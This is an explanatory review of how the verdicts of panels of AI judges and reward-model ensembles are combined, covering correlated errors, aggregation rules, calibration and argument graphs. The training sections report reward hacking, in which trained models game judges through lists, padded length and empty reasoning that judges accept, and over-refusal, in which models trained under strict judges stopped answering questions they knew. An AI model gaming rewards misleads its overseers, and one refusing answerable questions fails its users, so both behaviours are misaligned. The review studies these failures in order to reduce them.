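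The table doesn't support Kohli's broad conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. Giving all the weight to the best judge is a weighting scheme, and it would recover 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The results do show that modest adjustments to equal voting achieve very little when judges make the same errors.

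### Hard questions and disputed labels

A majority vote can be less accurate than independent voting would predict even when the judges share no bias, because errors also coincide when some questions are harder than others. Suppose nine judges always answer the same half of a set of yes/no questions correctly and guess at random on the rest. Each judge is right 75% of the time, and so is the majority. A simulation that treated all the questions as equally hard would predict 95% for the majority.

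Kohli's three difficulty groups are meant to allow for judges making the same mistakes, but they account for only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Ten groups account for 13.5%. The groups reflect how much people disagreed, and a question that people find easy may be hard for every model.

Even independent judges would have had fewer than nine effective votes on these datasets. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items of similar difficulty, which removes any link between the judges except shared difficulty. The average correlation was still 0.060, which gives nine judges 6.1 effective votes. Ten labels drawn at random from people's answers amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is below half the panel's size, but these human labels would fall below that threshold on SNLI and AlphaNLI. Four to six votes is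 therefore a fairer standard than nine, and the AI judges still fall well below it.

Counting every disagreement with the labels as a mistake also exaggerates how often judges err together, because on disputed items the most common label may be only one of several reasonable answers. All nine judges disagreed with the most common label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the most disputed third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the most common label. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

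Disputed labels can't explain all of the shared mistakes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and its lowest number of all was on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote. The judges also tended to see contradictions. "Contradiction" was the wrong answer in about half of the 51 cases where all nine failed, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

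Changing the instructions made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### The best judge and the average judge

Users need labelled examples to find the best judge. On MNLI, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick came first and second, 1.7 points apart. With 200 labelled items, the standard error of each judge's measured accuracy would be about three points, so a user could easily pick the wrong one. Results from a similar task may not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, below the panel.

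A user without labels has to pick a judge more or less blindly, and can expect the accuracy of an average judge. On MNLI that was 67.5%. The panel was 4.5 points better than that, but no better than the best judge. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues had reported that panels of small, varied models judged better than a single large model. Kohli's results are compatible with that finding because, by Kohli's account, the study compared its panels with the average judge.

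*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with newer models. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option benchmark questions. The most common answer was right on 84.3% of them, which was better than the average model (74.6%) and 11 of the 15 models, but worse than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%). When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

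At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer them but that voting can't recover it. This is weak evidence, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The benchmark also tested only a plain vote, so a better rule might recover more. A few questions were also unfair, because some depended on a document the models weren't given and one had a self-contradictory answer option.

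### Which models err alike

Newer judges would probably make fewer mistakes than Kohli's, some of which date from 2024. But the mistakes that remain may coincide more often, according to Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33% and 13%.

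Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two independent models each pick the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time when they err, they will choose the same one in 54% of the cases where both are wrong. The high rates of agreement may therefore reflect the questions as much as any similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because the wrong answer gains support either way.

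Accuracy predicted agreement on errors better than a shared developer did. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 74% of the time, compared with about 60% for two average models. Accurate models mostly miss the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

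Kohli also found that choosing judges from different companies helps little. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Models from different companies can even be near-copies of each other. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly said that the models are related.

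Shared errors also distort rankings of models when one model's answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model X gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 20 wrong, but 12 of its wrong answers match the judge's, so it scores 72 instead of 60. Model Y gets all 80 right and 10 of the other 20. The judge marks those 10 correct answers as wrong but credits 6 wrong answers that match its own, so Y scores 86 instead of 90. Y's lead shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found both effects in their data, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves and underrating stronger ones.

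### Modelling the links between judges

When judges share errors, an aggregation rule can try to estimate them. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are each right 70% of the time. Whatever the true answer, they are both right on 60% of questions, both wrong on 20% and split on the rest. If both vote yes, the odds in favour of yes are 0.6/0.2 = 3. Log-odds weights, which assume independence, would put the odds at (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4. Judge 3, who is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the others, votes no, which gives odds of 4 in favour of no. Combining the votes correctly gives no, with a probability of 57%, but log-odds weights give yes, with a probability of 58%.

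Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, make this correction with a model that physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For a true answer *y*, the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(J\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big).$$

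The number $h_j$ sets how readily judge *j* votes yes. The coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together, beyond what the true answer explains. Comparing the two possible true answers gives the log-odds of yes:

$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}\big(W_{jk}^{(\text{yes})}-W_{jk}^{(\text{no})}\big)J_jJ_k.$$

If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the last sum disappears, leaving a weighted vote in which judges that duplicate each other get less weight. In the example, the weights of judges 1 and 2 each fall from 0.85 to 0.55.

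If the couplings differ, the level of agreement is also evidence about the correct label. Suppose judges lean only slightly towards "harmless" on harmless comments, but on toxic comments nearly all of them vote the same way, usually correctly. A nearly unanimous vote of "harmless" then suggests that the comment is toxic, because harmless comments rarely produce so much agreement. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance, while the ideal rule's error rate falls to zero. The proof doesn't show how often real panels behave this way.

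Like Dawid–Skene, the method needs no known correct answers. The tests used ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the version with separate couplings has to estimate 110 numbers to describe them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

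| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Ising model, same couplings | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

Both Ising models beat the ordinary weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. The same-couplings version, which is itself a weighted vote, achieves most of the gain, so better weights can evidently help a correlated panel more than Kohli's results suggest. The tasks and judges differed from Kohli's, though. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, the standard that Kohli's panel failed to meet, so the Ising models may fall short of it too.

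The judges' individual biases also caused errors on the summaries. About half of the summaries were accurate, so a majority vote that was right only 56% of the time suggests that most judges gave nearly all of them the same verdict. Correcting for each judge's bias raised the share of correct verdicts to 73.7%, before the method accounted for any dependence between judges.

### Dropping weak judges or keeping them

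Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that users with some labelled examples should usually keep the whole panel and calibrate its output rather than remove the weak judges. A panel is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Adding up log-odds weights from judges with shared errors counts the same evidence repeatedly, which produces probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Calibration corrects these probabilities by comparing them with known answers.

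If each judge's error pattern is known, an ideal rule loses nothing by including weak judges, since it can ignore useless votes and reverse those of judges that are usually wrong. Weak judges can also reveal which questions are difficult. In practice, the error patterns have to be estimated from limited data, so including weak judges may make the results worse.

Li tested the idea on four benchmarks of answer pairs, with 38 to 174 judges on each, using half of the labelled pairs to set the weights and the calibration and the other half to test the result. Before calibration, smaller panels were more accurate. On JudgeBench (350 pairs), a weighted panel of the best three judges was right on 80.3% of pairs, and a weighted panel of all 38 was right on 73.9%. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6%.

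After calibration, the full panel had lower log loss than the best three or the best five judges on all four benchmarks. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. On JudgeBench, the loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the best five judges.

These losses are suspiciously low. When a panel favours the wrong answer, *p* is at most one half, so that pair adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total. A majority vote was wrong on 29.6% of the JudgeBench pairs, so its average loss should be at least 0.20, but its reported loss after calibration is 0.023. Calibration would have had to raise accuracy from 70% to about 97% to reach that figure, and rescaling a panel's probabilities shouldn't do that. Perhaps the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data, so the calibration step could learn the label instead of how far to trust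 the judges.

The advantage of calibrated full panels therefore needs independent confirmation. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they are higher for the smaller panel. If a user only needs to know which of two answers is better, and has labels to identify good judges, dropping the weak judges looks like the better choice.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had made errors independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, not 9.1%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right on 63.1% of items. Unanimity therefore suggests that a verdict is more reliable than most, but it is far from proof.

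The effective number of votes gives a reasonable estimate of how often a unanimous panel is right. An average judge on this panel was right 67.5% of the time, which on a three-label question gives a log-odds weight of ln(2 × 0.675/0.325) = 1.42. If we count that weight 2.18 times instead of nine, we get a predicted accuracy of 92% for a unanimous panel. This is close to the actual 90.9%, but the match may be partly luck, since the formula for effective votes describes variance and not the reliability of unanimous votes.

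Even a unanimous verdict may show signs that it is unreliable. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) calculate a risk score called SCUR for each verdict without using correct answers. The score rises if the panel's overall preference is weak, if individual judges are unsure, or if their stated probabilities don't match what the other judges' responses predict. Where the data allow, it also includes how far the probabilities move when the order of the answers is swapped or the grading instructions change. The method converts each signal into a percentile and combines the percentiles so that one extreme value is enough to produce a high score.

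In one case from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred answer A, but the human verdict was B. Counting the votes would have given no warning, but the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to changes in the conditions, and the item received a risk score of 0.967 out of 1.

Across five benchmarks, the half of the verdicts with the lowest SCUR risk scores contained 14.7% errors on average, compared with 17.4% for the half where the panel's average probability was furthest from 50%. When Ba and colleagues looked only at items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, SCUR separated right from wrong verdicts better than four simpler measures on all five benchmarks, though two of the benchmarks were too small for precise estimates. SCUR can't detect a mistake that all the judges make confidently under every condition, because it compares the panel only with itself.

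### Asking another model to decide

When a panel is divided, a developer may ask another model to read the competing answers and choose one. That model may well share the panel's weaknesses. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler case, in which a tool or a user suggests one answer to a question. They tested twelve models in eight domains, including arithmetic, logic and genetics. Before showing a suggestion, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The models accepted wrong suggestions more readily when these matched errors they typically made themselves.

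Kawada and Kellis propose a formula in which the final probability of an answer is proportional to $q^w t$. Here *q* is the model's original probability for the answer, *w* is the weight the model gives to its original view, and *t* is the boost from the suggestion, which is 1 for every answer that nobody suggested. Bayes' rule corresponds to *w* = 1. In arithmetic, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65.

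Suppose a model initially gives 60% to the right answer, 30% to its typical error and 1% to an unusual error, and that suggesting an answer gives it a boost of 10. With *w* = 0.4, the model favours the typical error over the right answer by 7.6 to 1 if someone suggests it, and the unusual error by 1.9 to 1. The Bayesian reader would favour the typical error by 5 to 1, but would favour the right answer over the unusual error by 6 to 1. Extra trust in familiar errors is therefore not irrational in itself. An arbiter is less likely to catch a mistake that it would have made too, and the low weights also make it too willing to accept unfamiliar mistakes.

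A model that can recognise a bad answer may still accept it. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A developer could avoid this by having the arbiter check each answer separately and a program discard the ones it rejects, but mistakes that the arbiter shares with the panel could still pass.

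## Combining reward scores that train a model

During training, a model adjusts its answers to earn higher scores, so it tends to find answers that the judges overrate. The methods so far rank answers that nobody wrote to please the judges. An aggregation rule that works well on those answers can fail on answers selected for their scores.

The scores often come from a reward model fitted to people's pairwise comparisons. Developers can use these scores without further training through best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to train the model that generates the answers.

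Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers is worthless but earns the top score because it contains a confident phrase. This flaw would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary answers. But best-of-10 selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of 10 answers, returns such an answer 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selection does so 63% of the time. Researchers call it over-optimisation when more search or training keeps raising the score while the real quality of the answers falls. Exploiting a judge's errors in this way is usually called reward hacking.

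Scoring answers with a panel of judges reduces the risk of picking an answer only because its score is too high, but errors the judges share limit the benefit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a panel whose mean score has normally distributed errors with variance *v*. They prove that the highest score among *n* answers is too high by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$ on average, leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to a question. Searching a thousand answers instead of ten raises this limit by 73%. Replacing one judge with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by only 23%.

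### Mean, minimum and penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble, or panel, of reward models. The first takes the mean and the second takes the minimum. The third penalizes disagreement by subtracting the variance of the scores, times a chosen number λ, from the mean. Suppose three reward models give answer X scores of 9, 9 and 1, and give answer Y a 6 each. The mean ranks X higher, at 6.33 to 6, while the minimum ranks Y higher, at 6 to 1. The third method also ranks Y higher unless λ is very small.

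| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.33 | 6 | X |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | Y |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.78 | 6 | Y |

Any λ above 0.023 puts Y first. Whether Y should come first depends on why the third judge gave X a 1. The minimum gives the right order if that judge noticed an invented fact that the others missed, while the mean gives the right order if the judge misread the answer.

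If the reward is the minimum of the judges' scores, a model has to fool every judge to get an undeserved high reward, whereas with the mean it may be enough to fool one judge badly. But with the minimum, a single judge that mistakenly gives a low score can determine the reward. With five judges whose errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the error in the minimum has about 2.2 times the variance of the error in the mean.

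Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for the combined score of *k* judges:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A smaller β gives low scores more weight. X's combined score is 6.33 when β is very large, 4.80 when β is 5 and 2.10 when β is 1, and it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Y always gets 6, so X ranks below Y once β drops below about 22. The penalised rule approximates this formula with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. Here the approximation is poor, since no weighted average of 9, 9 and 1 could be as low as the penalised score of −0.78.

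The formula assumes an adversary that reweights the judges to lower the score, subject to a penalty set by β, so it doesn't prove that caution is right. The paper also derives a Bayesian version without an adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score, and X gets 8.59 when β is 1. The argument for caution is that a model in training behaves somewhat like an adversary, since it moves towards whatever the judges overrate.

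### Scores on different scales

As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a question leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose the third judge adds 10 to both scores. X now has 9, 9 and 11, and Y has 6, 6 and 16. Every judge still prefers the same answer by the same margin, and X's lead under the mean is still 0.33. But the minimum and the penalised rule now put X first. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues solved this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

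Judges may also spread their scores differently. If one scores from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10, the first will dominate the mean. The usual remedy is to standardise each judge's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This gives every judge similar influence, including a judge whose scores are mostly noise. It can also discard how strongly each judge prefers one answer to another. If a program standardises the original scores of X and Y separately for each judge, every score becomes 1 or −1. X then wins under the mean because two of the three judges prefer it, and X and Y tie under the minimum.

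Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, standardises scores too. It generates several answers to each question, and, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out, converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If three answers score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.71, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, exactly as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects that this can give the least trustworthy score the most influence. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division, so small differences stay small.

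With several judges, the order of standardising and adding also matters. If the rewards are added first, the judge with the widest scale dominates the total, and standardising the total can't correct this. *JudgePanel* (2026) describes GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them.

### Two studies from 2023

Coste and colleagues needed to measure the true quality of millions of answers, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models built from the same pretrained model with the same data. The five differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and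 the order of the examples.

In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the penalised rule showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised rule reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the model trained on the mean, and by about 20% when it trained on the penalised rule. The model trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that only some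 of the judges overrated.

This design favours ensembles because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final grades. Apart from random noise, the labels were correct by definition, so the reward models couldn't learn from them any bias that the final test would detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. In a third task, reward models checked whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the source. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This let them compare ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy.

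On the Reddit summaries, the average single reward model of the largest size chose a summary that beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that averaged their members' scores did so 87.3% of the time with shared pretraining and 90% with different pretraining. A still larger reward model judged which summary was better. Because it had learned from the same preference data, the researchers also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

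The two studies disagree about how well the rules work. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. One possible reason is that their best-of-*n* tests used at most 64 answers per question, far fewer than the other study's 12,500, so the mean had fewer chances to fail.

They also found five reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. As they trained the assistant, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. The models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

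### Why reward models miss the same flaws

A reward model learns most of its language features in pretraining. In fine-tuning on preferences, it then learns which of those features go with better answers. Reward models that share pretraining start with the same features, so they are likely to learn the same shortcuts. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, when one reward model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining rated its choice higher than models with different pretraining did.

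Pretraining reward models differently can't remove a shortcut that comes from the preference data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and the data contained few very long ones to show where that preference ends. Suppose three reward models have learned to give 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for each extra word. Padding a summary with 100 words then raises its scores by 10, 11 and 12 points. The mean rises by 11 and the minimum by at least 10, and the scores differ too little for a disagreement penalty to cancel the gain.

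Like the SCUR risk score, these rules compare the judges only with each other, so they can't detect such an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule using only the judges' scores can, and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They also tested the rules on 120 school mathematics problems, using five judges' scores to choose one of 32 answers to each problem. The minimum and the penalised rule each chose a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test was too small to show which rule was better.

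Training an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining takes a lot of compute, and much of the work on reducing compute makes the ensemble's members share more of the same model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring layers to one shared model and got about the same final quality as with three separate reward models. But the separate models also used the same pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show what different pretraining would have added.

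### Panels of AI judges in training

Newer studies often replace reward models with general-purpose AI judges that follow written instructions. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using AI judges to score its answers against a list of criteria. Before this training, the model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores raised this to 0.296 and training on DeepSeek-V3.1's raised it to 0.338, but training on the mean of the two judges' scores raised it only to 0.307.

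Performance improved when the researchers removed the influence of answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. They gave each such answer the average reward of the other answers in its group, so that its GRPO advantage was zero, whereas a disagreement penalty would have pushed the model away from it. The change affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. The best version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

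That best version used GPT-4o-mini as one of its two judges, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test. The overlap may have helped, though training on GPT-4o-mini's scores alone gave a worse result than training on DeepSeek's alone. On a science exam graded against an answer key, the best version scored only slightly higher than the model trained with the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406).

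Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Strict judges usually rejected correct answers from the training set about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers, and the two models then refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals they had known before training. Single judges of the same strictness had produced refusal rates of 53% to 98%. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement would not help, because both methods guard only against scores that are too high.

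The models did better without any judges. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. When trained on these answers, the models scored almost the same on new questions as when trained on the true answers, and they refused only 9% and 11% of the former capitals.

Repeating such votes during training is riskier, according to *JURY-RL* (2026). If 90% of a group's answers agree and each earns a reward of 1, GRPO gives each agreeing answer an advantage of 0.33 and each dissenting answer −3. At 99% agreement, the figures are 0.10 and −9.95. The penalty for a dissenting answer therefore grows with agreement, even if the majority is wrong.

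Developers can keep a panel of judges out of training and use it to check the trained model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It credits an answer with meeting a criterion only if all three agree that it does, which is equivalent to taking the minimum of their scores. The model isn't trained against this panel, but it may still find errors that the panel shares with the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes models that were trained against reasoning judges and learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used for checking.

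Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how a panel of judges fails under long training. A Qwen model solved school mathematics problems, and four models, including the one in training, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The reward was the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted. The averaging method was probably not too lenient, because one very low probability greatly reduces the mean of the logarithms. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a lower reward than four probabilities of 0.6, although their ordinary average is higher.

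Giving the judge some true answers largely prevented the collapse. The researchers used a single judge, the model being trained, and included the true answer in 1% of its grading prompts. Accuracy then declined only slightly, and with true answers in 10% of the prompts, it stayed stable. This remedy is easy to apply in mathematics, but many of the tasks for which developers use panels have no true answers.

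## What counts as attack or support between two sentences

A developer who has no true answers to check a panel against can still examine the judges' reasons. A four-to-one vote against eating some leftover rice doesn't show whether the four judges have separate reasons or all rely on the fact that bacterial spores survive cooking. If they all rely on that fact, one good reply to it answers all four objections. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its vote, but people or other models can still check whether they are good.

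To rank answers in this way, a program needs to know which statements count for or against which others.

### Dung's argument graphs

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of which arguments in a dispute someone can reasonably accept together. It represents the dispute as an argument graph in which every arrow is an attack. The wording of the arguments doesn't matter. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that whether an argument is acceptable depends only on its position among the attacks.

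Suppose the dispute is about four-day-old rice and contains three arguments:

- Safe: The rice has been in the refrigerator, so it is safe to eat.
- Spores: Spores survive cooking, so bacteria have had four days to multiply.
- Cold: The refrigerator was too cold for the bacteria to multiply.

Spores attacks Safe, and Cold attacks Spores. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. Safe alone is not admissible, because it does not attack Spores. Cold alone is admissible, because nothing attacks it. Safe and Cold together are also admissible, and no larger set is, so the theory accepts these two and rejects Spores. The result would be the same even if four judges had put forward Spores and only one had put forward Cold.

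Spores and Cold disagree about whether the bacteria multiplied, so Spores arguably attacks Cold in return. Adding that arrow changes the result, because there are then two admissible sets that can't be enlarged, which Dung calls preferred extensions. One contains Safe and Cold, and the other contains only Spores. Safe is accepted if an argument has to be in at least one preferred extension (credulous acceptance), but not if it has to be in all of them (sceptical acceptance). The theory doesn't determine whether to add the arrow. That depends on whether Spores is a general presumption, which the temperature of this refrigerator overrides, or a rival claim about what happened in it.

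### Adding support

In a bipolar graph, an arrow can mean attack or support. Suppose a fourth argument, Test, is that the bacteria didn't grow in a laboratory at the same temperature. Test supports Cold. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set of rules for chains of arrows. A chain of supports that ends in an attack counts as an attack, so Test attacks Spores because it supports Cold, which attacks Spores. A chain that begins with an attack and continues with supports also counts as an attack, so an objection that the laboratory tested the wrong bacteria attacks Cold as well as Test.

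This seems too strong. Someone can consistently believe that the laboratory tested the wrong bacteria and that the refrigerator was cold enough, yet under these rules no admissible set can contain both.

Whether the rules make sense depends on what support means. Alfano and colleagues name two interpretations that have received the most attention. If support is *necessary*, a claim can't be accepted without its supporter, so an attack on the supporter counts against the claim. If support is *deductive*, anyone who accepts the supporter must accept the claim, so an attack on the claim counts against the supporter. Test makes Cold more likely, but Cold could be true without Test or false even if Test is true, so this support is neither necessary nor deductive.

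Accepting or rejecting whole arguments can also be too coarse. When Cunningham and colleagues built bipolar graphs of two European Parliament debates, none of the proposals under debate belonged to any preferred extension. Methods such as ArgLLMs instead calculate a numerical strength for each argument.

All of these theories start from a finished graph. A debate transcript contains only sentences, so someone has to decide where the arrows go.

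### Attacks that contradict nothing

Suppose the seller of a house argues, "The expert says the roof is sound, so it is sound." A buyer could attack this argument in three places.

- The conclusion: "The roof leaks."
- The premise: "The expert's report doesn't mention the roof."
- The step from premise to conclusion: "The seller paid the expert."

Philosophers call an attack on the step an undercutting attack, a term from John Pollock. The payment doesn't contradict anything the seller said, because the expert may have called the roof sound, and the roof may be sound, even though the seller paid. An NLI model should therefore label the payment neutral towards both sentences, but a program that draws attacks only where it finds contradictions will miss this attack. If the program compares each objection only with the conclusion, it will also miss the objection about the report.

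Suppose half of all roofs are sound, and independent experts approve 90% of the sound roofs and 20% of the unsound ones. A favourable report then raises the probability that a roof is sound from 50% to 82%. If experts paid by sellers approve 95% of sound roofs and 80% of unsound ones, a favourable report from them raises it only to 54%. Without a report, the payment leaves the probability at 50%, provided that sellers with sound and unsound roofs are equally likely to pay for one. The payment is relevant to whether the roof is sound only once someone cites the expert, so no single label for "The seller paid the expert" and "The roof is sound" is right in every context.

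Dung's theory can handle this attack because each node is a whole argument, including its inference. Many programs that build graphs from text use single sentences as nodes, so there is no node for the inference that the attack could target. Such a program can aim the attack at "The expert says that the roof is sound", but that sentence is still true.

Written definitions of the labels don't always settle such cases. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) defines an attack as a statement that undermines, contradicts or challenges another, which covers the payment. The payment fits two of Cunningham and colleagues' labels. Their definition of attack also includes undermining, but their "no relation" label covers statements that address different aspects of a topic without directly supporting or contradicting each other.

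### Three kinds of support

Support varies in the same way. Each sentence in the table supports "The roof is sound", but only one of them entails it.

| Kind of support | Example | Correct NLI label | If the example is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Every part of the house is sound." | Entailment | The roof may still be sound |
| Evidence | "The ceilings stayed dry all winter." | Neutral | The roof is less likely to be sound |
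| Necessary condition | "The roof beams are intact." | Neutral | The roof is not sound |

When a sentence states a necessary condition for a claim, the claim entails the sentence, as a sound roof must have intact beams. Intact beams are weak evidence for a sound roof, but a broken beam refutes the claim. If a graph records all three sentences as "support", it loses this difference, and readers can't work out from it what follows when someone refutes one of them.

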